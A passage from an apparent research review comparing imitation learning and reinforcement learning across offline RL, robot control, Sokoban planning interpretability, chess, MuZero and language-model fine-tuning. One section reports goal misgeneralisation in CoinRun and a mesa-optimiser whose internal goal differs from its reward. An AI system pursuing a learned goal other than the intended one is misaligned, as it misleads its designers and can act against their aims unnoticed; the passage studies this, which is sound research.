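Without tuning, CQL was no better overall than cloning. Tuning helped, but in all three tasks, switching from expert to noisy data improved results more than switching from cloning to tuned CQL. The noisy data included failed attempts, which show what happens when an action goes wrong. On tasks with human demonstrations of hand movements, the differences were small and did not consistently favor one method. In small grid worlds, cloning did best when the demonstrations were optimal and started from the same places as the tests, while offline RL did much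 better when the starting places differed.

### Joining pieces of different routes

Offline RL can also produce routes that no demonstrator took by combining parts of several recorded trajectories, which is called trajectory stitching. Suppose some recorded travellers walked from the kitchen through the hall to the cellar, and others walked from the study through the hall to the library. Offline RL can combine parts of these routes into one from the kitchen through the hall to the library, even though nobody walked from the kitchen to the library.

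If entering the library earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, Q-learning gives the step from the hall to the library a value of 1. It then gives the step from the kitchen to the hall a value of 0.9, which is the value of the next step multiplied by γ. Q-learning can therefore find the route from the kitchen to the library even if no training example contains the whole route.

Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates recorded actions given a desired total reward, has more trouble here. Every recorded trip from the kitchen ended without a reward, so these trips don't favor the hall over the pantry. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this Decision Transformer's central limitation compared with value-based methods. The supervised path-finders in ALPINE had the same difficulty when no training path to the target passed through the necessary node.

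One round of improvement over the demonstrators may not be enough either. Suppose one in ten travellers who entered the hall continued to the library. A method that evaluates the travellers' existing behaviour and then improves each choice once gives the hall a value of 0.1, because it assumes that later choices stay the same. Full offline RL gives the hall a value of 1, because it assumes the best choice at the next step too. Kumar and colleagues found that, on seven Atari games with noisy data, CQL did much better than a method limited to one round of improvement.

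Robot and maze benchmarks test stitching more directly. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) describes a kitchen dataset in which a robot completes separate subtasks but never the whole job. In one of the paper's maze experiments, the recorded trajectories had an average return of 3.98 and a best return of 47, and Decision Transformer scored only slightly above the average. The paper's own sequence model, which first infers a hidden variable representing a plan, reached the goal from random starting positions. *QHyer* (2026) shows a similar failure by Decision Transformer in another maze, where a value-based method and a sequence model guided by value estimates both reached the goal. The *QHyer* comparison consists of example routes, so it does not measure how reliably each method succeeds.

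Methods other than Q-learning can also stitch. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds an explicit graph from the recorded data and joins segments within it. Other methods relabel supervised examples with additional goals, so a trip that failed to reach the library can still help the network learn to reach the cellar.

A network's representations affect whether it can join parts of different trajectories into a new route. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes exact stitching, where two trajectories pass through the same state, from generalised stitching, where the meeting points do not match exactly. For example, two travellers may see the hall from opposite sides. A network that treats the two views as unrelated cannot carry value from one route to the other. But if a network groups different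 rooms together, it may join routes that are separated by a wall with no door.

Successful stitching is a limited form of planning, since the agent handles new combinations of starts and goals by working out the later consequences of each step. It relies on connections found in the data. If someone locks the door between the hall and the library, the stored values still lead the agent towards that door until it receives new information.

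### Imitation and RL in robot policies

Researchers have also made this comparison with vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA, which is built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, to pick up an object and place it on a plate in simulation.

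One version learned by SFT on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program; more demonstrations than that brought little improvement. The other learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. Both started from a model trained on 140 demonstrations, and both trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions. The table gives success rates for some of the tests.

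| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The RL model did better in every row, but it also did better under training conditions. A fairer measure of generalisation is how much of its success under training conditions each model kept. On new table surfaces, both kept about 90 per cent. When the object moved during an attempt, the RL model kept 79 per cent and the SFT model 37 per cent. RL's largest advantage was therefore in what Liu and colleagues call execution, which covers the positions, starting poses and disturbances in the last three rows.

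A likely explanation is that the motion planner's demonstrations followed similar efficient paths, while the RL model visited a wider part of the workspace and held its gripper at more angles during training. The RL model learned to try again after a failed grasp, but the SFT model often continued as if the grasp had succeeded. In one example, the SFT model kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

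*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger SFT baseline, obtained by using only 2,000 demonstrations and stopping training early. Its table groups the tests into changes in appearance, changes in objects or language, and changes that affect execution.

| Training | Training conditions | Appearance | Objects and language | Execution |
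|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| RL, 1 million steps | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| RL, 2 million steps | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| RL starting from the SFT model, 1 million steps | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| RL with a penalty for departing from the SFT model, 1 million steps | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |

Against the better baseline, fully trained RL lost almost all of its advantage under changes of appearance but kept a large advantage in execution. The half-trained RL model was worse than SFT under training conditions and with new appearances, but 21 percentage points better at execution. Greater overall skill alone therefore does not explain its robustness to disturbances.

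The last two rows show that how the methods are combined matters. Starting RL from the SFT model gave good early results, but execution improved only slowly. The other combination started RL from the original, lightly trained model and penalized it for differing from the SFT model's action probabilities in situations that the RL model had reached itself. The penalty faded to zero by step 300,000. This method resembles DAgger with an imperfect expert, and it matched RL's average result on the new conditions with half as much interaction. Most results come from two training runs and some from only one, so small differences mean little.

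### Recovery without planning

These robot tests provide little evidence about planning. Picking up one object and placing it on a plate does not require choosing between long sequences of actions. The model also receives only the current image, so when an object moves, it can react to the new position without comparing possible futures. A test of planning could put the target under another object, so that the robot has to move that object first, and vary the order of the steps between training and testing.

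The experiments also do not show that reward itself produced the gains, because RL changed the loss, the coverage of the data and the learner's exposure to its own mistakes at the same time. The motion planner's demonstrations rarely included recoveries, so SFT on demonstrations with failed grasps and corrections might close much of the gap. Another useful control would be a robot version of the tandem experiment, in which a second model trains on everything the RL model experienced, including its failures and rewards.

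*VLRLA* (2026) tested a similar idea by training a robot model with supervised learning on records of another model improving through RL on six tasks. The records included rewards, and the trained model could use rewards from its own attempts to adapt during a test without changing its parameters. On six new tasks, its success rate averaged 7.3 percentage points higher than that of π0.5, the imitation-trained policy it started from. A comparison method that adapted without reward information did worse on three of the new tasks and equally well on the other three. Like the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the model learned an active strategy from passive records.

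## Interpretability: planning inside networks trained on games and navigation

Sokoban is a puzzle game that is hard to win without planning. The player pushes boxes onto target squares on a grid but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several researchers have trained networks on this game with reward alone and then looked for plans in the networks' internal activity. Examining this activity is a more direct test of whether goal-directed training can make a network plan than observing its behaviour.

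### Sokoban agents trained on reward alone

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a policy gradient method. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. The agents were model-free, meaning no part of the network was trained to predict the next state and no built-in algorithm searched through possible futures.

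Their network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square. It repeatedly updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. The standard version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, and each of these runs is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an earlier calculation. This design suits step-by-step planning on a grid, but it does not specify what the numbers should mean.

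After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels. A memoryless network with 26 times as many parameters solved 96 per cent, and an agent that used a learned model to simulate possible futures solved 84 per cent. A program generated the levels, and none of the test levels appeared in training, so memorised solutions cannot explain these results.

Guez and colleagues also looked for behaviour typical of a planner. When they trained DRC on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. It also solved about 5 per cent more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. A large set of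 good rules of thumb might produce some of the same behaviour.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent for stronger evidence of planning. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

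They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

For most squares, the correct answer is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 60 of 64 squares are "never", a probe that always gives this answer is right 94 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages separate scores for each of the five possible answers. The same probe gets a macro F1 of only 0.19. Probes that read the agent's memory scored far higher than probes that read the board, so the memory probes were not simply working out the moves from the layout.

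A more powerful probe might construct a plan that the network doesn't contain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a navigation task by decoding all the steps of a plan at once. If the decoder predicted the steps one after another, its early predictions could constrain the later ones and make the sequence look like a plan. The small probes on single Sokoban squares avoid this problem because they cannot combine information from different squares.

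When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which two searches start at opposite ends and meet in the middle.

Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box it needed to push from next. Over the following ticks, the network replaced the route with a longer one that worked.

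Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' scores, which measure how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later did, rose steadily during this time. The rise shows that the plan was getting closer to the agent's eventual behaviour, though that behaviour could still have been a mistake.

### Changing the plan

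To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a direction in activity space, w, for each possible answer. They added this direction to a square's activity g:

g′ = g + w.

In one set of 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. The researchers added the "never" direction to squares on the short path and an arrow at the beginning of the long one. In another 200 levels, they did the same for two routes the agent could push a box along. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table compares edits based on trained probes with edits of similar size based on random probes.

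| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied greatly between probes, but their averages were always lower. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed on squares they had not edited, as expected if the network had recalculated the route.

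They had designed these levels by hand, and the effect is weaker on difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested edits on hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3 per cent of the time. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1 per cent of the time. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes should go and to derive its own movements from that.

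Once the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually abandoned a bad plan and formed a better one. It therefore keeps revising its plan as it plays.

### What extra thinking time buys

Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can never reach the second box. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but solved most of them when it stood still for several steps.

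The researchers could partly replace the extra time by adding an arrow to the plan that made the network plan to step into the corridor, or one that made it plan to push the first box aside. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it had always failed. Extra time therefore seems to help by letting the plan extend backward from the far end of the corridor before the agent makes an irreversible move.

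Taufeeque and colleagues found the same on ordinary levels. Making the agent stand still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, but more than 16 steps reduced it slightly. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

They also found that the agent often takes extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points per step. At the start of these circles, the probe's score for the plan was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at similar times in other levels. During the circles, the plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the beginning, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

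Reward can explain this habit. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6 points, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a six-step circle therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by training new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

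### How the network builds a route

Probes show what information a network stores but not how the network calculates it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the calculation to the network's weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers per square. A channel is one of these numbers across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there.

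To test the labels, they repeatedly erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels picked at random still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

The network builds a route in several stages:

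- Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place the first pieces of a route next to them.
- Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They prefer to continue straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extending weights carry these values back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
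- Where two routes require different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers confirmed the last stage in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon disappeared, but when they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

The extending weights contain part of a transition model, because they encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in a given direction. The training objective did not require such predictions. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent's policy must contain this kind of information, and in this network researchers found some of it in particular weights and saw the agent use it to plan.

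It is less clear whether the network performs search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting how good each is and choosing the best. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no such process, though with low confidence. The later analysis found that routes compete, but the network does not compare their lengths. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network still plans by the definition of Bush and colleagues.

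The later study analysed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others trained from different random starts. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents without internet access a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 per cent of Bush and colleagues' findings. They did better at probing than at causal interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This is a weak independent replication, because Chung worked on both papers and the agents' language models may have seen the original paper in training.

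### How much of this comes from reward?

The Sokoban results show that training on reward can produce planning, but not that reward is necessary or that it is enough for every network. Guez and colleagues used the same reward to train a network with an ordinary memory that was not laid out like the board. It solved 74 per cent of levels, and a smaller network of this kind gained nothing from standing still, so DRC's repeated local updates matter. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

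Training networks to imitate an expert might also have taught them to plan. Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks to copy an expert's moves, and the larger network again generalised better to new levels. However, they compared only how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves. Probing these networks for routes and giving them extra time to compute would show whether they had also learned to plan.

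Walking in circles is the behaviour most likely to depend on reward. An expert with a finished plan has no reason to circle, so an agent trained to imitate its moves would not learn to. The reward-trained agent learned to circle from the consequences of its own hasty moves. Agents generally gain this advantage from training on their own behaviour, because a learner may need a different amount of time before it can act well than its teacher did.

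### Unfamiliar levels

Every test level arranges the walls and boxes in a new way, so the network's method must work on layouts it has never seen. Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network formed another, and when a wall disappeared, it could switch to a better route. A sense of direction alone is not enough to pass this detour test. They present these cases as examples and do not measure how often the agent succeeds.

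The network's final part, which turns the memory into a move, accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares. To run the network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this part in the 2024 study with probes that work on any size. Without further training, the modified network solved 13 per cent of a collection of levels with both sides longer than 10 squares, and 19 per cent of those with one longer side. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels.

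These figures look low partly because the collection is difficult. The network solved only 45 per cent of the collection's levels within the original size. On medium levels, the probes' move also differed from the original final part's move in more than a fifth of cases, and some of those moves may have ruined a level that the plan would have solved.

A simpler test used long zigzag corridors that require few choices. The network solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger board, no matter how long it stood still. The 2025 analysis suggests that it failed because a route has to remain active while it grows. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, longer routes became stable and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. The method could therefore handle much longer routes than the trained weights allowed.

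All these levels have the same rules and goal. The network stores the effect of a push in its weights, so it would probably plan badly if a push moved a box by two squares. It also never received the goal as an input, and no experiment tested whether it could leave one target empty or put a particular box on a particular target. The evidence supports planning that carries over to new layouts and, less reliably, to larger ones, but there is little evidence about new tasks.

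### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans et al., 2023) instead studied agents that could sense only their own movement. They were trained by reinforcement learning to reach a point at a given distance and direction, and their general-purpose memory had no built-in layout of space.

The agents reached the goal in about 95 per cent of attempts in new environments. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used information from about 1,000 earlier steps. The researchers found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memory, as well as units that responded to collisions. An agent that senses its own movement can detect a collision when it tries to step forward but doesn't move, and many such collisions reveal where the walls are.

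The maps were selective and depended on the task, as expected when only reward shapes what a network remembers. They still show that a network can learn to map a new place without passive exploration or a loss that scores its predictions of the surroundings. The blind agents had a strong reason to build a map because they could not see where to go. An agent that can see the goal might do well while remembering much less about its surroundings.

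*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites these maps as an example of model-free training producing an internal representation of the world. It contrasts them with agents that are built with a separate world model, because the designers of those agents already know where the model is and how the agent learned it.

### MuZero's model and its own policy

MuZero is an agent of the latter kind. Its original paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), describes three learned functions:

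s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state s⁰. The function g takes an internal state and an imagined action a, and predicts the reward r and the next internal state. The function f predicts a policy p and a value v from each internal state. Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to try out many sequences of actions before every move.

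*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the model is trained to predict rewards, values and improved policies, and doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent would see. The aim is value equivalence, as described by Grimm and colleagues, which allows a model to be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these quantities.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) tested how useful MuZero's learned model is beyond the behaviour it was trained on. The model predicted the value of unseen policies poorly, which limited how much planning with it could improve on the current policy.

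MuZero partly avoids this because its search more often tries actions that the policy already favours, and the model is more accurate for those actions. If the policy gives a door in the building of 16 rooms a probability of 1 per cent, the search will rarely try it, so a large error about what lies behind the door does little harm. But the search is then also less likely to find a shortcut behind it.

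A new goal would make this limitation more serious, because the right actions might then be ones that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least reliable for those actions. Chen and colleagues' offline agents had a similar problem when their policies led them into areas that their world models had hardly been trained on.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers a comparison with networks that learn from examples of good play. The program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with search. The network learned by fitting games and search results from self-play, so its training targets contained the results of looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network without search, when it has to choose a move in a single pass through the network.

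"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles that have one best sequence of moves and whose first move is hard to judge without considering the later ones. One of its methods was activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one input into its calculation for another and measures how the output changes. Patching the activity at squares to which pieces would move later in the best sequence had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. The network therefore represented future moves and used them to choose the current one.

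Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often the network uses it. They also followed only one sequence of moves in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network considers several sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although how it does so varies greatly with the position.

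Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works but doesn't determine the move. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A failure to play the best move is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot plan, just as the Manhattan network's illegal moves were weak evidence that it had no map.

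### Why distilled search blurs the line

Leela's network learned by supervised training, but its examples came from a process aimed at winning. MuZero combines supervised training with the aim of winning even more closely. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), its training compares the policy the network predicts with the policy its search produces.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Starting from these probabilities, the search examines 100 continuations, of which 20 begin with the first move, 75 with the second and 5 with the third. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards 20, 75 and 5 per cent. Next time, the network gives the second move the highest probability before any search, and the search can start from those probabilities and look further ahead.

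This transfer from search to network is called distillation. Of the four factors, the loss is the same kind that behavioural cloning uses, with a target at every step, but the data come from the learner's own games, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher is an improved version of the learner, and the search takes rewards and predicted results into account. DAgger is similar but needs an outside expert to provide corrections, whereas MuZero produces its own.

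Distillation also makes it harder to tell whether the finished network plans. It may have learned to repeat part of the search internally, or to recognise positions in which the search usually prefers a certain move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a case study on chess, uses the term "amortized planning" for moving the computation for planning into training. Guez and colleagues asked whether one should deny that a network plans if it learned from examples to reproduce a planning process almost perfectly, and they preferred to judge by behaviour. Transfer depends on whether the network can calculate a new answer in a position where no stored one fits. Leela's look-ahead suggests that training on search results can teach at least some of this ability.

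The chess results suggest that a network can learn look-ahead from a loss that only compares its output with a target, provided that the targets depend on what happens several moves later. They are not evidence that passive imitation produces planning without goal-directed training, because search produced the training examples.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

A network can also plan or navigate well towards something its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points (10), and in training it was always at the right-hand end.

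The agent became good at reaching the end of new levels. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it often avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, missed the coin and continued to the end. Its skills had carried over, but it pursued a different goal from the one they had rewarded, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

The reward was correct in every training level, but an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level behave identically there and earn the same reward. Training on that reward therefore cannot select between the two goals, and more training on such levels would not help. Which goal the agent learns depends on the network's inductive bias, and going right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin. Imitation learning has the same weakness, as with the robot that located a cup using the bowl beside it.

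Agents are less likely to learn the wrong goal when their training levels vary in whatever distinguishes it from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels and found that agents missed it less often as the share of such levels rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. This fairly narrow variation was enough because it separated the coin from the end of the level.

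Experience without reward may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin after training on the usual levels and then continuing to learn, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. Unlabelled experience can show an agent that two things it had always seen together can occur apart, but it cannot by itself reveal which goal the designers meant.

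Inspecting a network could reveal a wrong goal before it causes trouble. In the Sokoban network, researchers can see that planned routes grow from the targets, so they can tell what the plan is for. Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They found a small difference between its internal goal and the reward, since the strength of a planned route does not reflect the penalty for each step. The difference is harmless here because the network usually chooses shorter routes anyway. In a network with a less readable plan, a similar difference could go unnoticed until the training goal and the learned goal called for different actions.

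## Language models: whether reinforcement learning transfers further than supervised fine-tuning

For language models too, policy gradient with a reward for correct answers works like SFT on the correct answers the model has just found. Much of the difference between SFT and RL should therefore come from whose answers the model trains on, how many there are and how varied they are. Many comparisons of the two methods don't keep these factors equal.

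### New rules for a card game and for city streets

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on two tasks.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the cards are a jack, a nine, a four and an ace. Under the training rule, 10 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 24. Under the test rule, the same sum gives 25, and the model has to find (11 + 9 + 4) × 1 instead. The prompt always stated the current rule, so it contained all the information the model needed.

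In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets and had to recognise landmarks on the way. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test required relative turns such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images, replacing black suits with red ones in the card task and New York with cities around the world in the navigation task.

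SFT and RL started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table gives the results for the changed conditions.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, new rule, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets, new rule, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets, new rule, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
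| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Streets, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The street figures under the new rule count single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8 per cent of steps right would finish a ten-step route without a mistake only about two times in five. The figures for new cities match 3 out of 18 at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so that test may contain very few routes. The decline after SFT may come from one route, but the improvement after RL is too large to explain that way.

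RL improved scores under the new rules by 3 to 11 percentage points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from the fall in scores after SFT. Before the extra training, the model could already give relative directions in the text version 80.8 per cent of the time. The rule never changed during training, so neither method required the model to keep reading it. The CoinRun agent's training was similar in that the coin was always at the end of the level. RL seems to have preserved an existing ability and improved it slightly, while SFT replaced it with a habit learned under the training rule.

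The methods differed in their loss, but also in that RL let the model revise its answers. A checking program responded to each answer, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts and the program's responses in its input. Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text version of the card game. RL improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.99 with ten. Much of the transfer in this task therefore depended on the chance to revise an answer.

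In the image version of the card game, SFT did worse than RL even under the training rule, and ten more runs with different settings did not fix this. RL made the model better at recognising the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that the many reasoning tokens dominate the SFT loss and that the few tokens naming the cards hardly affect it. SFT's low score under the new rule is therefore partly due to its failure to learn the original task.

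RL needed SFT to work in these experiments. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original model in the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program could not score. But when RL started from a model that had been through too much SFT, it did not restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. This is unsurprising, since RL rewarded only answers that followed the old rule.

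### One answer per problem or eight

RL and SFT can use the same amount of computation but different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on several answers to each problem, while SFT often trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on maths and 12 benchmarks from other fields.

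Their RL method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each problem and compares them with one another. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

If two of the eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With GRPO, a model therefore learns mostly from problems that are moderately difficult for it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Hou et al., 2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this implicit selection and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow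 the gap.

In their first comparison, Hou and colleagues used one correct answer per problem for SFT. The answers came from the stronger model Qwen3-14B, from the model they had just trained with RL, or from a mixture of the two. ACPBench tests reasoning about actions and plans in 13 planning domains, and MMLU-Pro consists of difficult questions from many subjects. The last column shows the average score on the ten non-maths benchmarks other than MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

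| Training | Maths | All 12 other benchmarks | ACPBench | MMLU-Pro | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| SFT, stronger model's answers | 50.3 | 34.9 | 45.3 | 1.1 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 51.3 | 38.7 | 58.0 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained, 30% stronger | 51.9 | 40.1 | 53.4 | 21.3 | 44.5 |

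All the trained models did about equally well at maths. RL had the highest average on the other benchmarks, but on ACPBench, the planning benchmark, it scored almost eight points lower than the SFT model trained on its own answers. That model was trained on only one answer per problem and no planning tasks. ACPBench combines seven kinds of task in one score, so the score can't be used to tell whether the model became better at choosing long sequences of actions.

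### Scores below guessing

Most of RL's advantage in this comparison depends on the MMLU-Pro scores. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10 per cent, but the model trained on the stronger model's answers scored only 1.1. Not knowing the subject is unlikely to produce a score so far below chance. More probably, the scoring program often found no answer it could read, for example because the model ran out of space or wrote its answer in an unexpected form. Hou and colleagues do not explain the low scores, and finding the cause would require the models' responses.

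Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, RL's lead over SFT on its own answers shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.6, and its lead over the 70–30 mixture from 3.7 to 0.2. If unreadable answers did cause the low scores, SFT with a single answer per problem already transferred almost as well as RL.

The same doubt applies to how much RL itself transferred. Four of the 12 benchmarks account for nearly nine tenths of its improvement over the starting model: ACPBench, the two versions of MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 10.9 to 42.9. The average improvement on the other eight benchmarks was 1.7 points. The starting model had not been trained to answer questions, so RL on maths may have taught it to finish with a readable answer as well as to reason better.

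### Matching the number of answers

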